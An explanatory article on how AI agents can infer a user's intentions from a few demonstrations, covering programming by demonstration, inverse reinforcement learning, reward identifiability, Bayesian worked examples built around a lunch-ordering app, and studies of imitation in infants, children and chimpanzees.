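# Inferring a User's Intentions from a Few Demonstrations

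## What it means to infer intent from demonstrations

Inferring intent from demonstrations means working out what a person wants by watching them do a task. The person records the task once or a few times, on a computer, on a phone or with a robot, and an AI agent then has to do it alone in different circumstances. Researchers have worked on this since the 1970s under the names programming by example, programming by demonstration, imitation learning and learning from demonstration. The approach is appealing because most people can do a task more easily than they can describe it. It is hard because a recording shows what the person did but not their reasons, which the agent needs in order to adapt to new circumstances.

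### Two lunch orders

Suppose a user orders lunch through a delivery app on two days and records the screen each time. Both times the user closes an advert, answers a message, picks a restaurant that happens to be both the nearest and the cheapest, declines cutlery and pays with the company card. The next week the user asks an agent to order lunch. By then the nearest restaurant is no longer the cheapest, or the user has switched to an app with different screens and buttons.

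Each recording is a *demonstration*, which teaches an agent by showing a person carrying out a task. It contains a *trajectory*, the ordered sequence of situations and actions (advert on the screen, tap the cross; list of restaurants, tap one of them). The agent has to infer the rest. The *intent* is what the user wants to bring about, including the conditions that an acceptable result must meet, such as lunch at the office, perhaps at the employer's expense. The *procedure* is the steps the user takes, their order, and the checks made along the way. A *preference* is a stable way of choosing among acceptable options, such as picking nearby restaurants over distant ones or declining cutlery. *Incidental behaviour* is whatever does not serve the intent, such as slips, interruptions, and steps forced by circumstance. Here, the message was an interruption, and the user had to close the advert.

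Most of this sorting looks easy to anyone who knows about office lunches, but the company card is harder to classify. It could be a condition, because the employer pays for lunch and using a private card would be a mistake. It could be a preference between two acceptable cards, or the app may have preselected it without the user giving it any thought. If the new app rejects the card, an agent should stop and ask under the first reading, but use another card under the other two. Closing the advert was incidental, but an agent that meets an advert still has to close it, so it isn't safe to leave out every incidental action.

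Repeating a demonstration does not settle what the user intended either. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes a common method in robotics, which is to collect several demonstrations under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays the same as essential. Applied to the two lunches, this method would treat answering a message as part of ordering food. The method depends on incidental details varying between demonstrations, and a user who records two ordinary working days has no reason to arrange that.

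### Replay, imitation and reward inference

The simplest way to use a recording is to play it back, as macro recorders have done for decades. Allen Cypher (1993), in *Watch What I Do*, a collection on programming by demonstration, complained that macro recorders are too literal. In his example, a user drags the icon of a document called "May Advertisement" to a backup disk. By the time the macro is replayed, the icons have moved, so the same mouse movement puts "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder. The lunch recording would fail in the same way on the first day without an advert, because the tap meant to close the advert would land on whatever is now in that corner of the screen.

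Checking the screen before each step can prevent some of these errors. *PreAct* (2026) describes such a check for computer-use agents, AI agents that operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. After the agent finishes a task, PreAct turns the run into a small program. On later runs, it compares the screen with the expected screen before every step and hands the task back to the full agent if they differ. This would catch the missing advert but probably not the problem with the restaurant. Last week's restaurant is still on the list and every screen looks as it should, so the order goes through even though the restaurant has lost one of the two qualities for which the user may have chosen it.

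Imitation is the next step up from playback. A *state* is the agent's situation as far as the agent can observe it, such as the screen, the time and the delivery address. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as a tap or a keystroke. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) defines the field as deriving policies from examples that pair states with actions. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2019) explains the advantage over playback with a distinction from control theory. A policy driven by the clock runs "open loop" and takes no account of disturbances, while one driven by the state gets feedback at every step. For example, an agent that has learned to tap the cross when an advert is on screen does nothing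 when there is no advert.

With only two recordings, though, imitation can't determine which rule the user followed. In both, the user tapped a restaurant that was both the nearest and the cheapest. "Choose the nearest" and "choose the cheapest" therefore reproduce the user's choices equally well, as does "choose the top entry" if the app sorted its list by price. Which rule the agent learns depends on how the learning method generalises, which the user doesn't control. A mapping from one app's screens to taps is also of little use in another app. Imitation copies faults as well, so a policy trained on these recordings is likely to answer messages in the middle of an order. Even varied demonstrations can cause problems. Ravichandar and colleagues give the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that allows only one action per state may average the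 two and drive into the obstacle.

The third response is to look behind the actions for what made them worth doing. A *reward function* is a rule that scores situations or actions by how much the user wants them. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the other way and infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their argument for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes it, was that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then took up tasks such as driving, where people trade off several aims at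 once and would struggle to write the trade-off down. They treated the expert as maximising a weighted sum of known features. For lunch, such a sum might be:

score = *a* × nearness + *b* × cheapness + *c* × no cutlery + *d* × company card

Learning then means finding weights that rank the user's recorded choices highest. The weights carry over to the new app, since a near restaurant is near in any app, and they determine which restaurant to pick when the nearest is not the cheapest. The lunch agent needs these weights, but the two recordings are not enough to determine them. The chosen restaurant was both the nearest and the cheapest, so it ranks first whether the weight is all on *a*, all on *b*, or split between them. Ravichandar and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

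The assumptions cause other difficulties. Somebody has to choose the features, and if those are distance and price, no weighting of them can express that the user picked the restaurant for its vegetarian menu. These methods also typically assume that the demonstrator was optimising something throughout, so if the user answered a message while ordering lunch, they treat answering messages as part of a good order. Finally, an agent that can score outcomes still has to work out which buttons to press. The classical methods did this by reinforcement learning, which took a large number of trial runs. This is now much less of a problem, since an agent built on a language model can often navigate an unfamiliar app unaided.

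A reward over finished lunches also leaves out the procedure the user followed. If the user always reads the allergy notice before paying, an agent that skips the notice will usually still get the same meal delivered. Ravichandar and colleagues list plans (ordered subtasks with constraints between them) as something to learn separately from policies and rewards. An agent acting for a particular person will often need a plan as well as a reward.

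### From macros to language-model agents

The idea of programming a machine by showing it what to do is older than the research on it. *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) mentions factory robots that recorded the movements as operators guided their arms by hand, and a system called TORTIS with which four-year-olds programmed a small floor robot. Cypher considers David Smith's Pygmalion, written in 1975, the first proper system for programming by demonstration on a computer.

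Halbert's own system, SmallStar, added recording to a simulation of the Xerox Star, an office computer that pioneered the desktop with icons. Halbert summed up the basic idea as "Do What I Did", but observed that users seldom want exactly the same thing done again. The difficulty was in interpreting the objects they selected. A document in a recorded program might be a constant, the result of an earlier step, or a placeholder for whatever document the user supplies next time. The user might also have chosen it from among others for some property it had. This last case caused the most trouble, because the user had searched by eye and the machine had recorded only the click. Halbert's example is a list of three files, A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, from which the user deletes the first and the last. The rule could be "all BASIC programs", "BASIC programs whose names begin with A", or "everything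 that begins with A". In a later chapter, *SmallStar*, Halbert added that giving the two deletions as separate examples would not help. The restaurant in the lunch orders poses the same problem, because the app records which one the user tapped but not the comparison the user made before choosing it.

This became known as the data description problem, after Halbert's remedy. SmallStar did not try to infer the reason. It gave every object a default description (icons, for instance, were always described by name) and let the user change it afterwards to "the first in the folder", "ask me each time" or "any". An earlier version asked the user during the recording, which was intrusive.

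Cypher's introduction to a 1993 book on eighteen systems named inferring the user's intent as the main challenge for all of them. In Cypher's example, a user selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email. The user might mean the subject line, its first four words, any subject that begins with "Re:", or anything about next week's meeting, but a word processor would most likely record the second through last words of line three. Among the systems in the book, Eager compared several examples to get the missing information, Turvy let the user point at what mattered, and Peridot asked the user to confirm its interpretation. In a successor volume, *Your Wish is My Command*, Lieberman still called generalisation the central problem.

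Robotics developed similarly. According to Billard and colleagues, the playback methods of the early 1980s stored positions and forces and divided them into subgoals, and the field then moved from copying movements to generalising across sets of demonstrations. Roboticists came to separate *what to imitate*, which is close to intent, from *how to imitate*. The second question arises because a robot's limbs differ from its teacher's, much as a new delivery app differs from the old one.

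The early desktop systems lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. Cypher's word processor, for example, had no stored knowledge that "Re:" marks a reply. In his foreword to the same book, Alan Kay expected that large models of human common sense would one day connect to user interfaces and recognise people's goals, but he left open whether this could work without the user stating the goal. He was thinking of CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, but the knowledge came instead from language models.

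Earlier web recorders such as CoScripter relied on hand-written rules and broke when a page changed. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) turns a browser demonstration into a graph of subtasks and gives each one to a language-model agent, which works towards the subtask's purpose and can ignore the recorded clicks. *UI-Mate* (2026) puts the demonstration into the model's context next to the instruction and moves to the next subtask once the screen shows that the current one is complete. Its formal definition measures success the same way with or without a demonstration, so the recording helps the agent do a task that is defined elsewhere. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) separates tasks that a user interleaves, such as the lunch order and the message. *Work2Skill* (2026) converts screen recordings into *skills*, text files of instructions that an agent loads when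 a matching task comes up.

### One user, a few recordings

A language model has ample evidence of why people close adverts, but other people's habits don't show whether this user cares more about distance or price.

In *Quick on the Uptake*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built MobileIAR, a set of phone tasks that records, for every step, both the action a particular user took and all the actions that would have fulfilled the request. Comparing the two shows when an agent chooses an acceptable action that differs from the user's own. GPT-4o, an older model, working with a text reader and without information about the user, chose an acceptable action in 36.9% of steps for English-speaking users and the user's own action in 30.8%. The set covers 40 users, but 31 of them are synthetic, made from rewritten recordings of the other nine, so the variety between users is based on a small group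 of people.

Demonstrations can also help without conveying any preference, and the two effects are easy to confuse. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave an agent 85 slide-editing tasks. On 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, a demonstration divided into labelled subgoals raised the pass rate from 76.7% to 90.7%. On 42 precisely worded tasks, it made no difference. This fits the idea that demonstrations matter where words leave something open. But the checks on the vague tasks accepted any reasonable result, such as any shared font size and weight for "make title and subtitle consistent". So the agent gained know-how, such as which keystrokes open a text box, but the experiment did not test whether it had learned what a given user likes.

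"A few" means roughly one to ten recordings, and often the low end of that range for a single task. The number is limited by users' patience, because each extra example makes them repeat by hand the chore they want to automate. *PBD using version space algebra* reports that users in a study of a text-editing system did not want to demonstrate more than one or two iterations.

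## Why a few demonstrations fit many intentions

Two recordings of lunch orders could not show whether the user wanted the nearest restaurant or the cheapest, because the nearest restaurant was also the cheapest on both days. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much another recording would help. Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning identify ambiguities that no number of recordings would resolve.

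### Bayes' rule and the lunch orders

The agent begins with a list of intents that the user might have and a probability for each. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. Each recorded action then favours the intents under which it was likely:

P(intent | demonstrations) ∝ P(intent) × the product of P(action | situation, intent) over all recorded actions

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for every intent and rescales the results so they add up to one.

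The last factor requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann-rational model, in which people tend to pick the better option and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. In a task with several steps, the reward of an action has to include what it leads to, because a step such as tapping a restaurant's name earns no reward in itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore use the action's *advantage* in the formula. This is the total reward the user can expect from taking the action, minus the total they could expect from the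 best available action.

Suppose the app lists two restaurants and the agent considers two intents, "nearest" and "cheapest", with a prior of 50% each. Under either intent, the preferred restaurant has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and β is 2.2. The user then picks the preferred restaurant with probability e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1), or about 90%. On the two recorded days, the user's choice had this probability under both intents, so the factors cancel and the odds stay at 50/50, as they would after a hundred such orders. If on the third day the nearest restaurant is not the cheapest, and the user picks the nearest, that choice has a probability of 90% under "nearest" and 10% under "cheapest". This single order moves the odds to about 9 to 1 in favor of "nearest".

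The variety of the demonstrations therefore matters more than their number, and how much they vary also matters. If one restaurant is only a few metres closer and the other only a few cents cheaper, the rewards might differ by 0.1 instead of 1. Choosing the nearer one then moves the odds to about 5 to 4, and it would take ten such choices to reach 9 to 1.

Repeated orders can make the agent sure that the user has a reason for the choice, while teaching it nothing about which reason it is. Suppose there is a third possible intent, under which the user doesn't care which restaurant it is and picks either with probability 50%. Each order from a restaurant that is both nearest and cheapest favours each of the original intents over this one by 1.8 to 1, and ten such orders favour each of them by more than 350 to 1.

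With so little evidence, the agent's conclusions depend heavily on its prior, its value of β, and its list of possible intents. An agent that starts 80% confident in "cheapest" will still be 80% confident after any number of uninformative orders, and one clear choice of the nearest restaurant will raise "nearest" only to about 69%. Agents can learn priors from other people's data, which helps if the user resembles those people. At β = 5, the same clear choice would move even odds to 148 to 1, so an agent that misjudges how often users slip will also misjudge what they want. An intent that is missing from the list can't gain any probability.

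### Rival programs in a text editor

The same arithmetic applied to SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from examples. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues built it around *version spaces*, as they describe in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (2001). A version space is the set of all programs in a chosen language that reproduce every example so far. Each new example removes the programs that contradict it.

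In one SMARTedit example, a user wants to delete all the comments from a web page's source code, where each comment begins with "<!--". The user moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. The cursor movement alone fits many programs, including "go to row 4, column 21", "go forward 42 characters", "go to just after the word *sample*", "go to just after *ample*" and "go to just before <!--". SMARTedit's first guess for the next comment, with a probability of 36%, was wrong because it went to the end of the word "example" further down. Its second guess, with a probability of 26%, was correct and went to the beginning of the next comment. After the user confirmed it, SMARTedit found the third comment with a probability of 93%.

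The first guess was wrong because of the prior. Lau and colleagues had observed that people often search for strings of about five characters, so they made five the most probable length. This favored "ample", which has five characters, over "<!--", which has four. With only one demonstration, a rule of thumb about string length was enough to determine what the editor did. The second demonstration corrected the error only because the word "sample" happened not to precede the second comment too.

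SMARTedit could act without settling on one program. It ran all the surviving programs on the current text, added up the probabilities of those that put the cursor in the same place, and offered the user the most probable place. Programs that lead to the same next action don't have to be told apart yet, but their differences may stay hidden for a long time. One test task was to convert an array of numbers from one format to another, 117 times over. After two examples, SMARTedit had a program that worked on the third through eighteenth items. The nineteenth crossed the end of a row, where two programs that had agreed until then made different predictions, and the wrong one was more probable. The researchers counted the task as taking nineteen examples to learn, but it would have taken three if the irregular item had come earlier.

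Most of the tasks were easier. Of 30 test tasks, SMARTedit learned 18 from one or two examples, though one of the researchers gave the demonstrations and knew the system well. General learning theory would not have predicted such good results. The standard bound that Lau and colleagues cite requires

m > (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of candidate programs, ε the error rate one will accept, and δ the accepted risk of missing it. For 1,000 candidates, an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, that comes to about 100 examples. The bound is a guarantee for randomly drawn examples and makes no use of knowledge about which programs are likely. SMARTedit did well on two examples because its designers had limited the language to sensible edits and ranked them. It did badly where the first examples were too much alike.

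### Reward functions that fit equally well

Programs that disagree somewhere can in principle be told apart by an example from that place. Reward functions are harder to separate, because some of them agree on every action the user would ever take. This problem is as old as the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which reward functions make a given policy optimal. The test is that in every state, the user's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative action *a*. In matrix form:

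(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action *a*

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the user's policy and under action *a*, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and every inequality holds. A user who cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any action, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another useless solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever the user did in each state and zero to everything else. For the lunch order, that would mean the user wanted to make those taps for their own sake.

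The noisily rational model eliminates the zero reward, because a user with no preferences would choose at random and the recordings show that this user doesn't. Other ambiguities remain. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described an important one in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, or *potential*, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* as follows:

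R′(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, suppose the screen with the full basket has a potential of 3, every other screen has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Reaching the basket then adds 2.7 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 3, which the discount reduces to 2.7, so the two cancel. Along any route through the app, the total discounted reward changes only by an amount that depends on the starting screen. No recording can therefore show whether the user enjoys having a full basket and dislikes leaving it, or only wants lunch.

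Cao and colleagues counted how much remains open when the demonstrator is noisily rational in a closely related sense. Let an app have 10 screens with 4 possible actions on each. The reward function then consists of 40 numbers. Complete knowledge of the user's behaviour supplies only 30, because the four probabilities on each screen must add up to one. Ten numbers remain free, one for each screen. Their theorem gives all the reward functions that fit a policy π:

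f(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + v(*s*) − γ × the expected value of v(*s′*)

Here λ corresponds to 1/β, and v can be any function of the state. It represents how good the user considers it to be in that state, including everything that may follow. Behaviour reveals the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it makes possible later, and the observer can divide that sum between the two in any way.

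### When the ambiguity matters

Many of these differences have no practical effect. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between *representational* and *experimental* ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in any environment, so an agent can ignore it. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they differ only in scale and starting point. Experimental ambiguity is between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour where the user was observed but different behaviour somewhere else, such as "nearest" and "cheapest".

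Whether shaping is harmful depends on how the agent stores the reward. In Ng, Harada and Russell's form, the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, and it cancels in every environment. But suppose the agent has learned one number for each button on each screen, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. In the old app, the "Add" button led to the basket, so the number for that button included the extra 2.7. In the new app, "Add" leaves the agent on the menu. The agent still gets the extra 2.7 with each tap but never incurs the penalty for leaving the basket, so it may keep adding dishes.

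Skalse and colleagues proposed a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward function does harm. Even unlimited data from one source leaves a set of reward functions indistinguishable. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in the set leads to the same result in the intended use. By this test, demonstrations are usually good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the user gave them, but not for finding the best policy in a different one.

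Suppose that in the old app 10% of lunches arrive late, and we can infer from the user's orders that ordering is worth 8 points on average, against 5 for going to the canteen. The user might give 10 points to a punctual lunch and −10 to a late one, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, or might give 8 points to both. Then the user moves to a city where half of all lunches are late. Ordering is now worth 0 points to the first kind of user, who should go to the canteen, and still 8 to the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen with any reward function. Wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions any values we choose. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which is a reasonable assumption because people do care whether lunch is late.

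Counterintuitively, they found that occasional mistakes make a demonstrator more informative. If a user always picks the nearer of two restaurants, we can tell that the user prefers it, but not by how much. If the user picks it nine times out of ten, then under the noisily rational model, β times the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. This works only if the mistakes follow the model and the choice is repeated often enough to measure how frequent they are, so one odd choice in two recordings is not enough.

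### Demonstrations in several environments

The remedy for experimental ambiguity is to watch the user in other environments. In Amin and Singh's setup, an experimenter chooses the environments, as a psychologist can rearrange a maze for a mouse. Each environment yields a set of reward functions that fit what the demonstrator did there. The true one must be in every set, so adding environments narrows the candidates. If the experimenter can make actions lead anywhere, a number of environments that grows only logarithmically is enough to determine the reward as closely as desired, apart from its units and zero point. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the one expected to give the most new information each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection. A constant reward fits the results of every experiment, since it permits any behaviour, and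 Amin and Singh exclude it.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because they assume a noisily rational demonstrator, whose choice probabilities carry more information. If the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments, or the demonstrator discounts the future differently, the reward function is usually fixed up to an added constant. For the app with 10 screens and 4 actions on each, this would mean 40 equations for 20 unknowns (10 unknowns per environment), though the equations must differ enough to be useful. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the method fails. If one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward, behaviour in both environments is consistent with either the original reward or the altered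 one. Cao and colleagues also warn that even when the solution is unique, two nearly identical environments magnify small errors in the estimated behaviour.

A new colour scheme in the same app therefore gives the lunch agent no new information about what the user wants. An order from a different office, where the cheap restaurants are far away, could be very informative. However, the theorems assume that the observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every reachable state, and two recordings cover only a few dozen screens. They also assume that the reward function is the same everywhere, but a user might pick the nearest restaurant at the office because the break is short, and the cheapest one at home.

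### What people want and how well they pursue it

All these results assume that the demonstrator pursues what they want either perfectly or with random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, habits, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

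Behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a user wants and how they choose actions to get it. For any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. The user who ordered the cheapest lunch may want cheap food and be good at finding it. They may also want the most expensive food and be consistently wrong about how to get it, or want nothing and tap from habit. In the noisily rational model, the second reading changes the sign of both the reward and β. The predictions depend on their product, and (−2.2) × (−1) equals 2.2 × 1, so they stay identical. Observing the user in more environments does not help, because the opposite reward with the opposite planner predicts the same choices there too. The consequences could be severe. Whatever an agent does on the user's behalf, some reward function compatible with everything observed makes its shortfall at least half as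 large as the worst possible one.

Scientists and learning algorithms normally choose the simplest theory that fits, but this rule doesn't exclude absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour are enough to regenerate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another combines a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward for doing exactly what the person did. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't exclude the opposite pair either.

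A sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. To work out what these people really thought the goods were worth, one would need to know the size of the bias for each product, which can't be read off their behaviour. The claim that a sensible pair is longer rests on an argument, not a proof, and the other steps hold only for programming languages in which the operations involved are short.

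An agent that orders lunch can easily dismiss the perverse readings, but not a milder version of the problem. Suppose one recording shows the user choosing the first restaurant in a list sorted by distance, and another shows them choosing the first in a list sorted by price. The user clearly doesn't scroll, but they may be content with whatever is at the top, or they may want something better and find scrolling tedious. Every recording of the user fits both explanations. The difference doesn't matter if the agent just copies the user, but an agent that can read the whole list in a moment needs to know whether to look further down.

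Armstrong and Mindermann describe several responses to this problem, all of which add assumptions about people. Owain Evans and colleagues had modelled particular weaknesses, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred these together with the person's preferences. Another group assumed that people are close to rational, so they started with a flexible, noisily rational model of the planner and let it adapt to a demonstrator's systematic faults. A third approach treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention, although those limits are hard to determine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking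 for the smallest sufficient set.

Replying this way means accepting the theorem and giving up on inferring intentions without assumptions. That is a small loss for an agent working from a few recordings, since it depends on prior assumptions anyway. It matters more whether the assumptions fit the user. A plausible one, such as "people who do not scroll do not mind", may be wrong for half of the users, and their recordings would not show the error.

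### Inverse planning with language models

Bayes' rule requires a list of possible intents and an estimate of how a person with each intent would act. Researchers used to write the list by hand and compute the actions with a planning algorithm. This approach is called *inverse planning* because it runs a model of planning backwards, from the actions to the goal. It was practical in small artificial worlds but hardly so in ordinary software, where there are too many possible intents to list.

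In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what someone prefers. In a separate call for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely each available action would be if that hypothesis were true. The method then combines these estimates by Bayes' rule, using ordinary arithmetic. For comparison, the study also tested versions in which the language model did the final calculation itself or did everything in a single call, along with an exact Bayesian calculation that used no language model.

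In *EARL* (2025), Pawar, Pedapudi and colleagues applied inverse planning to computer and phone use. Their algorithm proposes possible intents at several points during a task and requires no further training of the language model. They tested it with Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, on three collections of tasks on websites, phones and desktop software. It identified users' intent more accurately than the same models did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage was greatest when only part of the task was visible. Recognising early that someone is ordering lunch can help an assistant offer timely help, but it is easier than finding out why they chose that restaurant, because people order lunch in much the same way.

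Language models could also plausibly supply the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. They learn from more than behaviour, because people in their training text explain their wishes, admit mistakes and criticise one another's decisions. This should make it easy for them to reject the explanation that a user longs for expensive food but keeps failing to buy it. But it gives them no evidence about which of two ordinary motives a particular user has.

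*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model in this position. The model had to work out which arrangement of blocks someone was building. After a single action, putting down block D, it gave every candidate goal the same likelihood because nothing had yet distinguished them. Equal likelihoods are correct when the evidence is uninformative, and they leave the prior unchanged. In another case, the person had stacked block A on S and then C on A, and the model picked the goal that contained this stack. A lunch agent with two recordings in which the nearest restaurant was also the cheapest can act on its prior, wait for a day when the two differ, or ask the user.

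## Telling intended behaviour from incidental behaviour

It makes sense to ask whether the user wanted the nearest restaurant or the cheapest only if they chose the restaurant deliberately. A recording also contains incidental behaviour, and an agent that mistakes it for intended behaviour will draw firm conclusions from accidents. Incidental behaviour has several causes, and no single test identifies them all.

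### Six causes of incidental behaviour

| Cause | Example from a lunch order | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The user opens the wrong restaurant and goes straight back. | The user reverses the action within seconds and does not repeat it on other days. |
| Interruption | The user answers a message. | Lunch would be the same without it, and it is missing on quieter days. |
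| Exploration | The user opens four menus while looking for soup. | Most of the steps lead nowhere, and later recordings skip them. |
| Interface | The user closes an advert. | The app offers no other way forward, and other apps do not need the step. |
| Indifferent habit | The user always adds the drink before the main dish. | The opposite sequence fills the same basket, and the user doesn't object to it. |
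| Circumstances that day | The user collects the food because no courier is free. | The usual option was unavailable, and the user goes back to it later. |

Comparing recordings is the easiest way to find slips and interruptions. If a user answers a message during one lunch order in three, two recordings will both contain a message only one time in nine. Comparison does not help identify habits or steps the interface requires, since these recur every time. It can also make an intended action look incidental. A user who reads the allergy notice only when ordering for a colleague may do so in just one recording out of five, but still mean to do it.

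A choice reveals a preference only if the user could have chosen otherwise. Suppose the user wants the cheapest lunch, but the cheapest restaurant is closed and only the nearest is open. Ordering from the nearest is then no evidence that the user prefers it. An agent that wrongly assumes both were open will still move from even odds to 9 to 1 that the user wants the nearest, as it would after a free choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that some errors about the available options are harmless, while others lead a robot to believe the opposite of the truth. Such errors are easy to make with screen recordings because many constraints never appear on the screen. For example, the cheapest restaurant may have been open, but the user was eating with someone who dislikes it.

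The agent can also ask whether the result would change without the step. It may be able to answer from general knowledge, or it can rehearse the order up to the payment screen with the step left out. This test works well for the drink and the main dish, but it would lead the agent to wrongly discard checks. The user reads the allergy notice in case it contains something new, and on days when it doesn't, skipping it leads to the same lunch. For a check, the agent has to consider what the user would have done if the check had failed.

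### Infants and the light-box

Some psychologists believe that people consider what else a demonstrator could have done from infancy onwards. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light-box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Thirteen of the infants saw her do this with her hands free. For the other 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants got the box a week later, 69% of the first group touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of the second.

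The researchers concluded that infants evaluate the means an adult uses. An adult who has free hands and still uses her head presumably has a reason, so the head action may be worth copying. When a blanket occupies her hands, that explains why she uses her head, and the explanation doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free. Gergely calls this way of interpreting actions the *teleological stance*. The observer relates an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation, and assumes that people act efficiently within those constraints.

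Other psychologists dispute that the infants reasoned like this. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. They gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration, and about 70% then copied the head action even though the adult's hands were busy, according to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft. Another explanation is that infants need to support themselves on the table to lean forward, and copy best when they see the adult do the same. In an experiment in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, the adult held a ball in place with each hand, so her hands were busy but rested on the table. Infants often copied the head action in this condition, which the support explanation predicts but the rational one does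 not.

So it is doubtful whether 14-month-olds make this inference, but the inference is still sound. If a user pays by bank transfer although the app offers one-tap payment, the agent has some reason to think that the transfer matters to the user, but it has no such reason if one-tap payment was out of service.

### Copying steps that are visibly useless

Older children often copy steps even when they can see that the steps do nothing. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees from a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. An adult used a stick to get a reward out of a box. She first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. She did this with an opaque box and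 with a transparent one, in which the barrier was visible.

The researchers measured the share of each subject's stick insertions that went into the useless hole. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box had a median of 59%, which fell to 6% with the transparent one. Those that started with the transparent box had a median of 0%, which rose only to 8% with the opaque one, perhaps because they now knew how the box worked. The children's medians were between 71% and 80% with both boxes, even though the adult had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

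Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children not to copy useless steps. An adult tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children aged three to five for recognising that the feather was "silly". The adult then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, again with a useless step. Children who watched this were much more likely to perform the useless step than children given the objects without a demonstration, with odds 5 to 147 times as high, depending on the object. In a later experiment, the adult warned 29 children to watch for silly, extra actions and leave them out, but this did not significantly reduce copying.

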